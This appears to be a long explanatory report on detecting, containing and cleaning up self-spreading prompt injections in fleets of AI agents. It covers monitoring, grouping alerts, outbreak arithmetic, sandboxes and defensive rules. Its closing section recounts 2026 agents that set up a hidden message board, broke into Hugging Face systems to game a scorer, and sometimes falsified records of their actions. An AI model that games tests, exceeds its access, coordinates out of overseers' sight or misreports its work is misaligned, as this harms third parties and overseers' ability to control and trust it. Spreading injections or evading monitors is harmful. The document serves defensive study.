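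At the default setting, the guardrail performs well against new worms but less well on a new set of emails. The last column shows that perfect detection is unrealistic outside the conditions of the training data. Every worm in the tests contained an instruction to repeat its text word for word, and Cohen and colleagues did not test attacks adapted to the guardrail. The assistant they tested writes new drafts, whereas the output of an agent that forwards, quotes or translates messages would resemble its input much more often.

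In a fleet that writes 100,000 emails a day, a 1.5% false-alarm rate still means 1,500 false alarms from the guardrail, more than the 1,000 daily audits in the earlier example. But those drafts would mostly quote different emails, while infected drafts would all quote the same passage. An operator could therefore compare flagged drafts across instances and look for a passage that many of them share.

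### One audit for thousands of alerts

On the outbreak day in the earlier example, 16,000 of the 16,980 alerts came from one injection. If software groups those 16,000 together, reviewers have 981 cases and can examine all of them with their 1,000 audits. One decision then covers 16,000 harmful actions, and the share of harmful actions caught rises from 4.7% to 80%. The chance of discovering an unrelated scheming action on the same day also returns to 80%. After reading the injection, reviewers can search the logs for every instance that loaded it, which would lead them to most of the 4,000 harmful actions that the monitor didn't flag.

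*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that applies this principle to a different kind of attack. In these attacks, someone splits a cyberattack into small tasks and spreads them over many user accounts, so that each conversation looks like ordinary programming. The system scores each new request and groups it with earlier requests of similar meaning from any account. When a group has collected enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether they belong to an attack. About 99% of requests skip this second step, so most users notice no delay.

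When harmless conversations outnumbered harmful ones ten to one, the system caught 81 to 87% of attacks and wrongly refused something in 2.4 to 3.1% of harmless conversations. A monitor that judged each conversation alone caught 75% at a similar false alarm rate. At 100 to one, grouping conversations caught 66% of attacks and judging them alone caught 55%, at a false alarm rate of 1.5%. The benefit is modest, and operators are unlikely to accept refusals in 1.5% of harmless conversations. At the start of an outbreak, harmless activity also outnumbers harmful activity by far more than 100 to one.

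Copies of a worm should be easier to group than the pieces of a split-up task, because the attacker makes those pieces look different. Brown and colleagues found some support for this by accident when six testers attacked the system for two months. The system was good at catching repeated attempts to persuade a model to break its rules, because the testers reused variants of the same text under different accounts. It flagged requests more often as related activity built up across sessions. The system discards exact duplicates to reduce false alarms, but this would have to change for worms because the number of duplicates is the evidence of an outbreak.

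Software can group alerts wrongly in two ways. One is to split the alerts from a single injection into many groups. If the 16,000 alerts end up in 400 groups, reviewers have 1,380 cases and can read 72% of them. They will waste audits on repeats, but they will see the injection nearly 300 times and should realise that the groups belong together.

Merging unrelated alerts is more dangerous because one decision then applies to all of them. Suppose the 16,000 real alerts share a group with 800 false ones. A reviewer who reads one alert at random has a 5% chance of picking a false one, and may then dismiss all 16,000 harmful actions. Reading three alerts reduces the chance that all are false to about one in 9,000. But if a single scheming action is in the group, reading even 20 alerts gives only about a 0.1% chance of finding it. Reviewers would do better to read a few typical cases and the ones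 that fit the group least well. They should also avoid dismissing a group permanently, since an injection may later produce actions that resemble a familiar false alarm.

### How many agents are infected at the first catch

Grouping helps only after reviewers have caught harmful actions to group. The size of the outbreak by then depends on how fast it grows and how often reviewers catch a harmful action.

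Suppose that an infection starts with one agent and grows at a rate r per hour, so that e^(rt) agents are infected after t hours. Each infected agent takes h harmful actions an hour, and reviewers catch each action with probability q. Adding up the time that all infected agents have spent in that state gives (e^(rt) − 1)/r agent-hours. The expected number of catches by time t is therefore hq(e^(rt) − 1)/r. Setting this equal to one and solving for e^(rt) gives the number of infected agents at the first expected catch:

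I = 1 + r/(hq)

If the infection doubles every hour, r is the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69. Ten harmful actions a day make h about 0.42. When reviewers catch 80% of harmful actions, as on a quiet day in the earlier example, I is about 3. If the monitor never flags the injection, reviewers can find it only through random audits of one action in 1,000. They then catch 0.1% of harmful actions, and I is about 1,660.

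| Infection doubles every | Infected at first catch, 80% caught | Infected at first catch, 0.1% caught |
|---|---|---|
| Hour | 3, after 1.6 hours | 1,660, after 11 hours |
| 7 hours | 1.3, after 2.6 hours | 240, after 55 hours |
| Week | 1.01, after 3 hours | 11, after 24 days |

The number of agents infected before the first catch also depends on chance. With hourly doubling, about one outbreak in 20 would exceed 7 infected agents in the 80% case and about 5,000 in the 0.1% case. The second figure would be somewhat lower in a fleet of 10,000, where growth would already be slowing.

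The formula also assumes that reviewers read each alert immediately. If an alert waits eight hours overnight while the infection doubles every hour, 3 infected agents become almost 800. The first catch may also look like an isolated mistake. Replacing r with 2r in the formula gives the number of agents infected by the second catch, about 5 in the 80% case and 3,330 in the 0.1% case.

Counting copies works without suspicion scores. With Earlybird's threshold of 30 writers, an operator would notice the injection when roughly 30 agents had passed it on, which takes about five hours at hourly doubling. A monitor that catches 80% of harmful actions would notice it sooner, but random audits would take far longer. Counting also works on agents that spread an injection without carrying out its harmful task, as some did in the AgentWorm experiments. For these agents h is zero, so reviewers who look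 only for harmful actions never catch them.

### When the copies differ

Earlybird relied on some of a worm's text staying the same. Singh and colleagues expected attackers to write worms without constant content if such systems became common, and considered this a fundamental threat in the long run. Language models make it easier to vary a worm's text because they routinely reword what they read. Zha and Wang showed that an attacker can also search for injections that still work after being summarised.

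Rewording has a drawback for the attacker, however, because restated messages tend to drift. In the mind-virus experiments, the payloads that kept both their message and their ability to spread usually told each agent to copy them exactly. Papadopoulos and colleagues did not write in this instruction; it emerged from their selection process because it worked. So the injections that spread most reliably may also be the easiest to find by counting repeated text. But the experiments had no detector, and if operators started counting copies, attackers would have a reason to accept less reliable spread.

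Conventional malware can keep some features constant even when the rest of its code varies. In *The Infinite Mutation Engine?*, Hortea, Varlese and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write many versions of a program that steals data, at a cost of $0.41 to $0.73 per working version. When they told the model to avoid its earlier solutions, the versions differed so much in structure that some machine-learning classifiers could not group them. A single fixed signature still detected all of them, because the model never changed the places where the program's parts connect. A prompt injection is prose and has no such connections, but its effects may be just as constant. However an agent words the request, the stolen files may have to reach the same address, and the same start-up file has to change.

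An operator can also compare texts by meaning instead of wording, usually with *embeddings*. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Brown and colleagues' system groups requests by their embeddings. Its testers found that changing an attack's vocabulary could still split it between neighbouring groups and delay its detection, so the final version compares each request with several nearby groups.

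Another possibility is to look for themes that injections share. Of the most successful payloads in the mind-virus study, 99% dealt with consciousness or persistence and 93% were presented as some kind of protocol. But the researchers also produced payloads that spread well without these themes, and many ordinary business documents describe protocols.

Agents that resist an injection may provide the earliest warning. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends watching for requests that closely resemble ones the system has already refused. This check is meant to catch a user who keeps rephrasing a forbidden request, but it would also work for a worm. If an injection succeeds 2.9% of the time, the rate that OpenAI measured for GPT-6 Sol, there are about 33 failures for every success. An operator who collects those failures might see the outbreak before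 the second agent is infected. This only works if agents report the injections they resist instead of silently ignoring them.

### When the copies come slowly

Earlybird cleared its first table every 60 seconds, so it could not detect a worm that appeared less often than that. A worm like the one in Copilot for Word might produce a copy only every few days.

The main drawback of a longer window is more false alarms, because over a year a lot of harmless text will pass through 30 instances. Storage is a smaller problem. Suppose each of the example fleet's million daily actions contains 500 words. If the operator keeps one word sequence in 64, as Earlybird did with its strings, and stores each as an eight-byte *hash* (a short code computed from the text), a year of records takes about 22 gigabytes, not counting the lists of who wrote and read each one.

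To detect slow worms, Singh and colleagues suggested adding *honeypots*, idle computers that nobody has a legitimate reason to contact. An operator could similarly set up decoy agents that have a mailbox and access to shared channels but no work to do. If a decoy starts forwarding a paragraph, no assigned task would explain it. A slow worm has to avoid every decoy for weeks or months, so even a small chance of detection at each step would add up.

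### Harmless repetition

Agents constantly repeat text for legitimate reasons, such as filling in templates, adding legal disclaimers, quoting the emails they answer and loading the same project notes. Harmless repetition also caused false alarms in Earlybird. In long runs, more than 99% of them came from standard headers in email and web traffic. These headers had over 2,000 variants, and the researchers wrote a program to exclude them. Spam was harder to exclude because many email worms look like it. Popular downloads on the file-sharing network BitTorrent also set off alarms, since each computer that receives a piece of a file passes it on to others, much as a worm does.

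Quoted emails can cause false alarms in an agent fleet, just as BitTorrent traffic can in a network worm detector. A person's agent reads a message and quotes it in the reply, so the message is counted even if the operator counts only agents that read a passage and then write it. Most email threads involve only a few people and stay below a threshold of 30, but a company-wide announcement that everyone answers would exceed it. A reviewer can settle such a case with one audit, after which the operator adds the text to the list of harmless passages. The list should contain exact passages, not whole sources. If an operator exempts everything in the shared template folder, the count will miss an injection in a template.

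This work is ongoing because every new template or software update brings new repetition. But Earlybird's false alarms came from a small number of stable causes, which suggests that the work is manageable. It is not yet known whether the same is true of agents, whose output varies much more than network headers do.

### Logs that nobody can combine

Finding an outbreak this way requires somebody to see the activity of many instances together. A company's legal and personnel departments may have good reasons to keep their agents' logs from a central security team. Encryption creates the same obstacle on a network, and Singh and colleagues saw no way for a system like theirs to read encrypted traffic.

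An operator could reduce the privacy problem by pooling hashes instead of text. If two departments have matching hashes, they have seen the same passage, and neither has to show the other its documents. Hashes of short or predictable passages are less private, because someone can guess the text and check whether its hash matches. Changing a single word also produces a different hash, so this method misses reworded copies. Embeddings are better at matching reworded copies but reveal more about the content. The Virtual Donkey doesn't need pooled data because it compares an agent's input and output on the spot, but it can't detect whether the same thing is happening elsewhere.

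Each company sees even less of an outbreak that spreads between companies. If an email worm infects five agents at each of 1,000 companies, 5,000 agents are infected, but no company comes close to a threshold of 30. The model's provider is better placed to detect the outbreak because it may serve hundreds of those companies, and Brown and colleagues designed their system for such a provider. But some customers do not let the provider keep their data, and others run open models on their own machines. If a worm spread between models, as Zha and Wang's did between frameworks, each provider would see only part of the outbreak.

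Companies could instead tell each other what they find. Singh and colleagues point out that the first site to identify a worm can share its signature immediately, so each additional participant makes the system more useful to all the others. A bulletin that quotes a prompt injection will reach any agents that read security bulletins, so hashes or descriptions are safer to share than the text. Recipients also need to be able to check a warning before acting on it. Singh and colleagues describe how an attacker who knows the contents of an unpublished document could simulate a worm that contains phrases from it, and so trick automatic filters into blocking the document when it appears. This would waste only a few minutes of a reviewer's time if an alarm just led to an audit, but if alarms triggered automatic blocks, every company that received the signature would block the document.

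## Containing an outbreak and removing it from memory

Once an operator notices an outbreak, they have to isolate infected agents quickly enough that each infects fewer than one other on average (R < 1). Since R = k × p × D, agents must stay infectious for less than 1/(k × p) hours on average. Suppose an infected agent makes four contacts an hour and each succeeds with probability 0.63, AgentWorm's overall success rate. It infects about 2.5 others an hour, so the operator has to isolate it within about 24 minutes on average. If only 2.9% of those contacts succeed, the failure rate in OpenAI's test of GPT-6 Sol, the operator has more than eight hours.

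A few slow cases can greatly increase the average time to isolate an infected agent. If the operator isolates nine out of ten infected agents in five minutes each but takes five hours to find the tenth, the average is 34.5 minutes and R is about 1.4. Agents that spread the injection without doing anything harmful are likely to be among the slow cases.

Any delay after the alarm also makes the outbreak larger. If the number of infected agents doubles every hour, a four-hour delay multiplies it by 16, so 30 infected agents become 480.

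### A simulated quarantine of the internet

After the Code Red worm, Moore, Shannon and colleagues worked out similar limits for the internet in *Internet Quarantine* (2003). They simulated a worm that could infect 360,000 vulnerable computers. Each infected computer tried ten random internet addresses a second, and every attempt on a vulnerable computer succeeded. A fixed time after each infection, all the other computers learned of it and could defend themselves. The researchers ran each version of the simulation at least 100 times and judged it by its worst outbreaks (the 95th percentile), since a system designed for the average outbreak would often fail.

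They compared blocking all traffic from the addresses of infected computers with blocking any traffic that contained the worm's code. Blocking addresses kept the worm below 1% of vulnerable computers for a day only if the reaction took less than 20 minutes. An infected computer made 36,000 attempts an hour and about one in 11,900 reached a vulnerable computer, so it infected about three others an hour, or one every 20 minutes. R therefore equals 1 when the reaction takes 20 minutes.

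Filtering content worked with a reaction time of up to two hours. One description of the worm's code blocks every copy, whereas a list of addresses needs a new entry for every infected computer. The same difference applies to agents. At 2.5 new infections per agent per hour, an injection that starts with one agent takes about 110 minutes on average to reach 1% of a fleet of 10,000. An operator who can block the text everywhere at once has that long to act, while one who must isolate agents individually has an average of 24 minutes before each one infects another.

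Faster worms left much less time to react. When a worm made 100 attempts a second instead of ten, defenders had to react within 18 minutes using content filtering, or within three minutes using address blocking, to keep it from infecting more than 10% of computers.

Gaps in coverage were as damaging as delays. Content filters at the 100 largest networks covered 99.7% of the routes between networks, but the worm that made 100 attempts a second still infected at least 18% of vulnerable computers, however quickly the filters reacted. The location of the filters mattered too. Against the slower worm, with a two-hour reaction time, filters at the 40 largest networks kept infections below 5% of vulnerable computers, while filters at the edges of three-quarters of all customer networks let infections exceed 25%.

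Fleet operators can contain an outbreak more easily because agents often communicate through a few systems that the operator controls. But agents may also be able to reach each other by routes that nobody planned. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examined 14 deployments used to test agents. One of them ran each agent in its own container, an isolated environment for software, but by default the containers shared a network. The researchers passed three new messages from one container to another. Cutting off the receiving container's network stopped the messages, and the container could still run local commands. An operator who relies on isolation should therefore test it by trying to send data between the isolated agents.

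Content filtering also depends on the content staying the same. Moore and colleagues note that if every copy of a worm were different, filtering would work no better than blocking addresses. Links and skill packages are easy to filter because they don't change, but if agents reword the injection, the operator's time limit may fall back towards 24 minutes. The filter also has to check what agents load from memory, or it will miss copies they saved before the alarm.

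### Stopping one agent, a group or the whole fleet

Isolating agents interrupts their work, and the alarm may be false. Suppose that pausing one agent for an hour loses one unit of work, and that the damage and clean-up from each additional infection are equivalent to losing 100 units. An alarm suggests that 30 agents in a fleet of 10,000 are infected, the infection doubles every hour, and a reviewer needs an hour to check the alarm. If the alarm is real and the operator waits, 30 more agents become infected, a loss of 3,000 units.

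Pausing a single infected instance prevents about one infection, so it is worthwhile if the alarm has more than a 1% chance of being real, but it leaves the other 29 free to spread the injection. Pausing a group that shares a cause, such as the 300 instances that loaded the suspicious text, costs 300 units and is worthwhile if the chance is above 10%. Pausing the whole fleet costs 10,000 units, more than the outbreak would cost in that hour even if the alarm were certainly real.

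If the check takes four hours instead, waiting would allow 450 new infections, a loss of 45,000 units. Pausing the group is then worthwhile if the chance that the alarm is real exceeds 3%, and pausing the fleet is worthwhile if that chance exceeds 89%. The loss from a pause grows in proportion to its length, while an unchecked outbreak grows exponentially, so an operator with nobody on duty at night has more reason to pause agents automatically.

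These figures are invented, but they suggest that pausing the group is usually the best choice if the operator can identify it. One false alarm a day that pauses 300 instances for an hour would lose about 0.1% of the fleet's work. Pausing the whole fleet for an hour a day would lose 4%. A full stop makes more sense when the injection is in a file that every agent loads, when the logs don't show who has read it, or when the agents can do something irreversible, such as make payments.

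The operator can also restrict agents without stopping them. Schneier (2010), in *Internet Quarantines*, describes products that test computers before they join a private network and sometimes move those that fail to a separate network with limited capabilities. A suspect agent could similarly continue its own task but lose permission to send messages or write to shared memory. It could then no longer infect other agents, and a false alarm would disrupt less work than if the agent were stopped. This also limits the damage an attacker can do by planting harmless text that many agents will repeat in order to trigger false alarms.

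### Rules and labels inside the context

Some controls can slow an infection before anyone notices it. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) made an early proposal to label text written by agents. Its method, *LLM Tagging*, puts the sending agent's name in front of each message so that the recipient can distinguish it from a user's request. In tests with GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, tagging alone reduced the success rate of attacks by only 5%. Another method marked agents' text with a special symbol, but 76% of attacks still succeeded once the researchers had adapted the attack to it.

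Combining the two methods stopped every attack, while 3% succeeded when Lee and Tiwari combined tagging with an instruction never to change the user's instructions. But a label gives the model useful information without controlling how the model responds. Lee and Tiwari also wrote their attacks by hand, and they cite research in which automatically generated attacks got past defences of this kind.

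Written rules have the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues tested AgentWorm against three sets of rules that OpenClaw users had published. Without rules, the attack succeeded in 65% of trials on the four models tested. General advice to be careful reduced this to 55%. Adding a rule to treat outside content as data, never as instructions, reduced it to 53%. The strictest set also added a rule against agents editing their own files in response to a message, web page or skill package, and the rate fell to 37%.

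In the strictest case, attacks through skill packages still succeeded half the time. Zhang and colleagues found that the injection often ended up in the same file as the protective rules, and the model tended to follow whichever instruction was more specific. The short warning in the mind-virus study worked much better, but it was tested on a different model and against different attacks. Even the weaker result would help an operator somewhat, because at four contacts an hour, lowering the success rate from 65% to 37% extends the time limit for isolation from 23 minutes to about 40.

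### Controls outside the model

*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) argues for controls that a prompt cannot reach, because attacks adapted to a filter get past it more than 85% of the time. Zhang and colleagues tested two such controls that OpenClaw already includes. One limits the agent to a short list of harmless commands or disables the command line. The other runs the agent in a *sandbox*, a temporary container that discards any changes to the agent's files when the session ends.

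| Control | Agent edited its start-up file | Agent did the harmful task | Agent passed the injection on |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 71% | 76% |
| Limits on commands | 75% | 0% | 70% |
| Sandbox | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Limiting commands stopped the harmful tasks but hardly affected the spread, because OpenClaw agents edit files and send messages with other tools. Most of the agents exposed to the injection would still be carrying it, so an operator who saw only the middle column would wrongly think the problem was solved. A later version of the injection would still work on these agents if its task needed no commands.

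The sandbox prevented the injection from persisting, and therefore prevented everything that depended on persistence. The researchers looked for the injection in a new conversation, so the zero in the last column may not cover an agent that forwards the text before its session ends. Zha and Wang found that agents could still forward it without permission to write files. A sandbox also discards useful changes, such as an agent's notes about its user.

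Few operators seem to use these controls. Zhang and colleagues found 82 readable OpenClaw configuration files on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. None enabled the sandbox, and only three limited commands. Fifty-one required anyone connecting to the agent to authenticate, but that doesn't help against an injection that arrives through a channel the agent already trusts. The true share of operators who use these controls is uncertain, because many of the files were templates and people who publish their settings may be less careful than companies that don't. Some operators probably avoid the controls because they are inconvenient. One reported spending 20 to 30 minutes a day approving commands and then weakened the setting.

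Other controls act on outgoing messages. Moore and colleagues discuss a proposal to limit how often a computer may contact machines that are new to it. This could slow a worm up to tenfold with little effect on most legitimate traffic, but the worm would still spread exponentially. If an operator cut an infected agent's contacts from four an hour to 0.4, the time available to isolate it would rise from 24 minutes to about four hours, long enough for a person to respond.

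A single message to a large channel can infect many agents even under a strict limit on the number of messages, so the operator could require approval for any message to more than, say, ten recipients. OpenAI uses a related check in ChatGPT. When the assistant is about to send information from a conversation to a third party, the software either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission. Bulk messages are rarer than ordinary ones, so approving them should take less time than approving every command. An injection that spreads to one agent at a time would avoid this check, so the operator also needs the limit on new contacts.

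Agents can also run a *schema check* on the messages they receive, accepting only those in a fixed format. *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) finds that spreading injections are extremely hard to detect in A2A, a protocol that lets agents communicate without a central coordinator, because it lacks a validation system. In the travel example, a schema check might allow the research subagent to return only a hotel's name, a price and two dates, which leaves no room for a paragraph of instructions. The protection is weaker if the format includes a free-text field such as "comments", which many tasks need.

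### A defence against stored injections

Zha and Wang designed a defence, called RTW-A, for injections that return from storage. They describe such an attack as a chain of three events. An agent writes untrusted text to a file, the text later enters a model's context, and the model then takes a risky action, such as sending a message, running a command or changing trusted memory. Breaking any link stops the attack, so the defence breaks whichever link interferes least with normal work:

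- **Start-up files:** Agents cannot write to the files that define their identity and rules. Only an administrator can change them, through a signed update.
- **Working files:** Agents can write to these, but the software labels untrusted text and refuses to load it into the context of an agent that can take risky actions. Ordinary programs may still process the file if they return only a limited result, such as an error code.
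- **Long-term memory:** New entries go to a waiting area that agents do not load automatically. The software moves an entry to trusted memory only if it has an approved format, source and scope, carries little authority, and expires within a set time. A user's preference for morning flights could pass, while a standing order to forward messages would not.
- **Outside content:** An agent that reads an untrusted email or web page cannot take risky actions without approval until the operator resets its context or a separate check clears it.

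The label also passes to whatever the agent writes after reading untrusted text, and the model cannot remove it. Rewording the injection doesn't remove the label either, because the software tracks the text's source, not its wording.

Zha and Wang prove that no injection can complete the chain under these rules. The proof assumes that the software controls every relevant read and every risky action, that labels survive between sessions, and that the operator starts with clean files. These conditions are hard to meet. For instance, an agent with direct disk access might read a file without the software detecting it.

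In tests on one framework, the defence blocked all the attacks that Zha and Wang had demonstrated. They say it did not disrupt legitimate work, but they have not published how much delay it causes or how often it refuses harmless actions. Under the rule on outside content, an email assistant might need approval for almost every reply, because it reads messages from strangers all day.

### The effect on cooperation

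Agents that distrust each other may also work together less well. Wu and colleagues cite *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, which found that defences against spreading instructions can impair collaboration. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes the study's experiment, in which seven agents ran a simulated chemical laboratory and one compromised agent could spread malicious instructions that might lead to an explosion. The researchers measured how often the laboratory avoided an explosion and how often agents accepted harmless but unusual requests from each other.

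Without any defence, the laboratory avoided an explosion in 76.7% of cases. The researchers then gave each agent a false memory of having safely refused a malicious request, which they called a vaccine, and the figure rose to 83.3%. It reached 90.0% when the agents also remembered warning their colleagues. Cooperation stayed at about 87% throughout. Instruction-only safeguards did worse on both measures.

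So the loss of cooperation depends on the kind of defence. An example of a sensible refusal may help an agent tell malicious requests from merely odd ones, whereas a general instruction to be suspicious could make it refuse both. But even the better vaccine failed in one case out of ten, and the measure of cooperation does not capture every drawback of a defence. For example, an agent that is willing to help a colleague may still have to wait an hour for someone to approve its message.

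### Finding every copy

Isolation leaves the injection in storage, and removing it can take much longer than stopping the spread. During the Code Red outbreak, it was 16 days before most affected computers were free of the flaw the worm used, and thousands still had it after six weeks.

Zha and Wang list the kinds of storage that can return text to a model's context, including start-up instructions, profile files, long-term memory, daily notes, scheduled tasks, workflow files, scripts, saved summaries and logs of shared conversations. An operator should add to this list mailboxes, retrieval databases, installed skill packages and any documents that the agents wrote. Some files affect more agents than their location suggests. For example, Hermes keeps one personality file for a whole machine, so an infection in that file reaches every session there. Backups and templates also need checking,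 since they may produce infected agents months later.

A search that finds nearly every stored copy of an injection can still fail to end the outbreak. Suppose the injection left five copies with each of 2,000 infected agents, or 10,000 in total. If the operator finds 99% of them, 100 remain. In the earlier example with two exposures per agent, a single infected agent restarts the outbreak about 66% of the time. To have a 90% chance of finding every copy, the operator could miss only about one in 95,000.

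The operator should therefore bring R below 1 before reconnecting the agents, for example by write-protecting start-up files, blocking known copies and switching to a more resistant model. If R is 0.5 and each of the 100 missed copies infects one agent, those agents cause only about 100 more infections before the outbreak ends.

Cleaning agents without protecting them is much less effective, because cleaned agents can be reinfected. Zhang and colleagues modelled 40,000 OpenClaw agents that each contacted five others per cycle. When operators cleaned 5% of infected agents per cycle, the share of infected agents settled at 95 to 97%. When they cleaned 50%, the share was still 37 to 58%, depending on the model.

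The paper's equations imply that an outbreak would die out if operators cleaned more than 67% of infected agents per cycle for the most resistant model, or 81% for the least resistant. This doesn't quite support the paper's conclusion that cleaning alone cannot prevent a large outbreak, however often operators do it. But few operators could clean that fast, so the practical advice to prevent persistence is still sound.

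### Tracing descent from the logs

To find out how an injection spread, a reviewer can work backwards through the logs of what each agent read and wrote. The reviewer starts with an infected agent, finds the first time it wrote the injection, and looks for copies it had read before then. The agent that wrote such a copy is the likely source, and the reviewer repeats the process with that agent.

Suppose agent C posted the injection at 2:30, after reading it in a message from agent B at 2:10. B had loaded a shared note at 1:50, which agent A had written after opening a web page. The injection therefore came from the page and reached C through A's note and B's message. The reviewer also has to search forwards from the page, the note and the message to find other agents that read them. Twenty other agents may have loaded A's note without posting anything yet, and searching only for agents that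 misbehaved would miss them.

If an agent read several copies before it became infected, the logs may not show which one infected it. Differences in wording can help, because two copies with the same unusual phrase probably descend from the same earlier copy. If agents have reworded the text so much that a search no longer finds it, the operator can treat everything an agent wrote after it was infected as suspect. This approach will flag a lot of harmless text, but it doesn't depend on the wording.

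The resulting family tree also gives an estimate of R. Comparing R for agents infected before and after a new control was added shows whether the control is working. The most recently infected agents will look less contagious than they are, because they have had less time to infect others.

### Restoring agents in order

The family tree shows when the first infection occurred, so the operator can restore files from a backup made before then. A later backup may bring the injection back. Restoring is safer than deleting suspicious passages one by one, but the agents lose anything legitimate they have learned since the backup.

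The operator should restart an agent only after the sources it reads are clean. The operator should first block the outside page or package that carried the injection, then restore shared files and memory, and then restart the agents at the start of each pipeline. The agents that read their output can follow. A coordinator that reads reports from many agents and sends instructions to hundreds should be restarted late, with limits on its outgoing messages.

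Before reconnecting an agent, the operator can restart it several times in isolation to check whether it is still infected. Agents infected with AgentWorm repeated the harmful task after at least 78% of restarts on average. If restarts are independent, an infected agent has about a 1% chance of going three restarts without repeating the task. Some infected agents never do the harmful task, so the operator should also send a harmless message after each restart and check whether the reply contains the injection.

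When a clean agent takes over from an infected one, the operator should restart the task from the user's original request rather than pass on the unfinished work. Wu and colleagues tested agents on tasks whose earlier steps were already harmful, using 20 scenarios and four model set-ups. They generated the earlier steps with a modified model. Agents did something harmful in 0 to 5% of cases on normal tasks, and in 40 to 95% when they took over harmful work. The latter rate was 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when the researchers asked for the same harmful action directly. These were constructed cases, but they suggest that a clean agent may accept a bad plan because it looks like work in progress.

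The operator should return restored agents to service in small batches while counting copies of the injection. The wait between batches has to be long enough for the slowest carrier of the injection to act. A scheduled task that runs every Monday could hold a copy for six days without any sign of it, so a fleet with weekly tasks needs at least a week of observation before the operator can consider the outbreak over.

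## What happened in 2026 when many agents misbehaved together

In two incidents in 2026, large numbers of agents run by OpenAI misbehaved together, although nobody had set up an experiment to study that. The agents wrote messages to each other on message boards that OpenAI had not meant them to have. Neither incident was a worm planted by an outside attacker, but both involved shared text and large-scale joint misbehaviour, so they give some idea of how soon people notice such behaviour and what they do about it.

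### The Hugging Face intrusion

From 11 to 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into some systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability and ran the agents in an environment designed to have no direct route to the internet. GPT-5.6 Sol took part, but most of the activity came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and for collaboration between agents.

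METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models, worked at OpenAI's offices to investigate the agents' behaviour, with help from Redwood Research, another safety organisation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them turned an internal software-package server into a message board. By the end of 13 July they had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

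Many of these agents had tasks they could not solve. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. Hugging Face inferred that they broke in to steal the answers, according to the technical account quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). METR, which could examine the agents' written reasoning, concluded that they mainly hoped to learn how the automated scorer worked. METR's explanation is probably closer to the truth, since Hugging Face saw only what the agents did.

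More than 50 agents had joined the board within a few hours of the first message. If that took five hours, the number doubled about every 53 minutes. Later growth came partly from OpenAI launching more agents on 10 and 11 July. Early on 11 July, one agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers disclose data, and another reproduced it and posted the result. Hundreds of agents then dropped their other projects, and by the afternoon the vast majority of those using the board were taking part in the attack.

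Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions from 9 to 13 July, or about 3,900 a day. The reviewers in the earlier example, with 1,000 audits a day, would have caught about a fifth of that many. Grouping would have helped them less than it does with copies of a single injection. Hugging Face sorted the actions into about 6,280 clusters, or still 1,400 a day, presumably because the agents tried many different things. But it made those clusters to reconstruct the attack, and software designed to save reviewers' time might have made fewer.

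METR's account also has limits. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, and the two organisations agreed on seven questions, none about how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although METR says that any important redactions were acknowledged. The investigators had six days and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

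METR also found that about 7% of the transcripts contained false records of an agent's actions or their results. The alterations it saw were small tests, and the agents' reasoning about them concerned the automated scorer, not human reviewers. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless the two refer to different records. An operator tracing an outbreak through its logs would need to know which is right.

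### Who noticed what, and when

OpenAI had three warnings before the attack on Hugging Face began.

| Date in 2026 | Who noticed what | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An OpenAI team saw agents using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission | Agents went on using the server to communicate |
| 27 June | A security tool detected scanning inside the research network, and responders found the board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
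| 5 July | After the package server failed, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July |
| About 13 July | Hugging Face detected the intrusion | It cut off the agents' access and disclosed the attack on 16 July |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | Responders began stopping the test five and a half hours later |
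| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face found that they were investigating the same stolen credentials | OpenAI disabled the message board, blocked the test and went public the next day |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion about two days after the agents first took data from its servers. OpenAI's alert came on 19 July, more than eight days after that first theft, and the company took about nine days to connect its agents with the attack. A separate attack on OpenAI's own systems triggered the alert, so OpenAI might have taken longer if the agents had not attacked those systems.

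For several days, OpenAI and Hugging Face each had half of the evidence. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an autonomous agent system, but the company did not know which model ran it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its data. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) recounts that OpenAI discovered its own role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that they had already been revoked. The two companies made the connection within a day of comparing their findings.

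Hugging Face's detection of the intrusion is slight evidence for comparing events instead of judging each one alone. Its software uses a language model to sort security signals, and the company says it found the intrusion by correlating those signals. Language models also helped it analyse the log of more than 17,000 events in hours, a task that would usually have taken days. The commercial models it tried first refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it used an open model on its own machines. An operator who plans to investigate a worm with a language model should check in advance that the model will read the evidence.

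Stopping the agents took longer than identifying them. Between the alert on 19 July and the first steps to end the test, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, such as access keys, from one of OpenAI's data stores. OpenAI had shut down all known work with that family of research models by 23 July, but it found one more version running and shut it down on 29 July.

### Warnings that reached people

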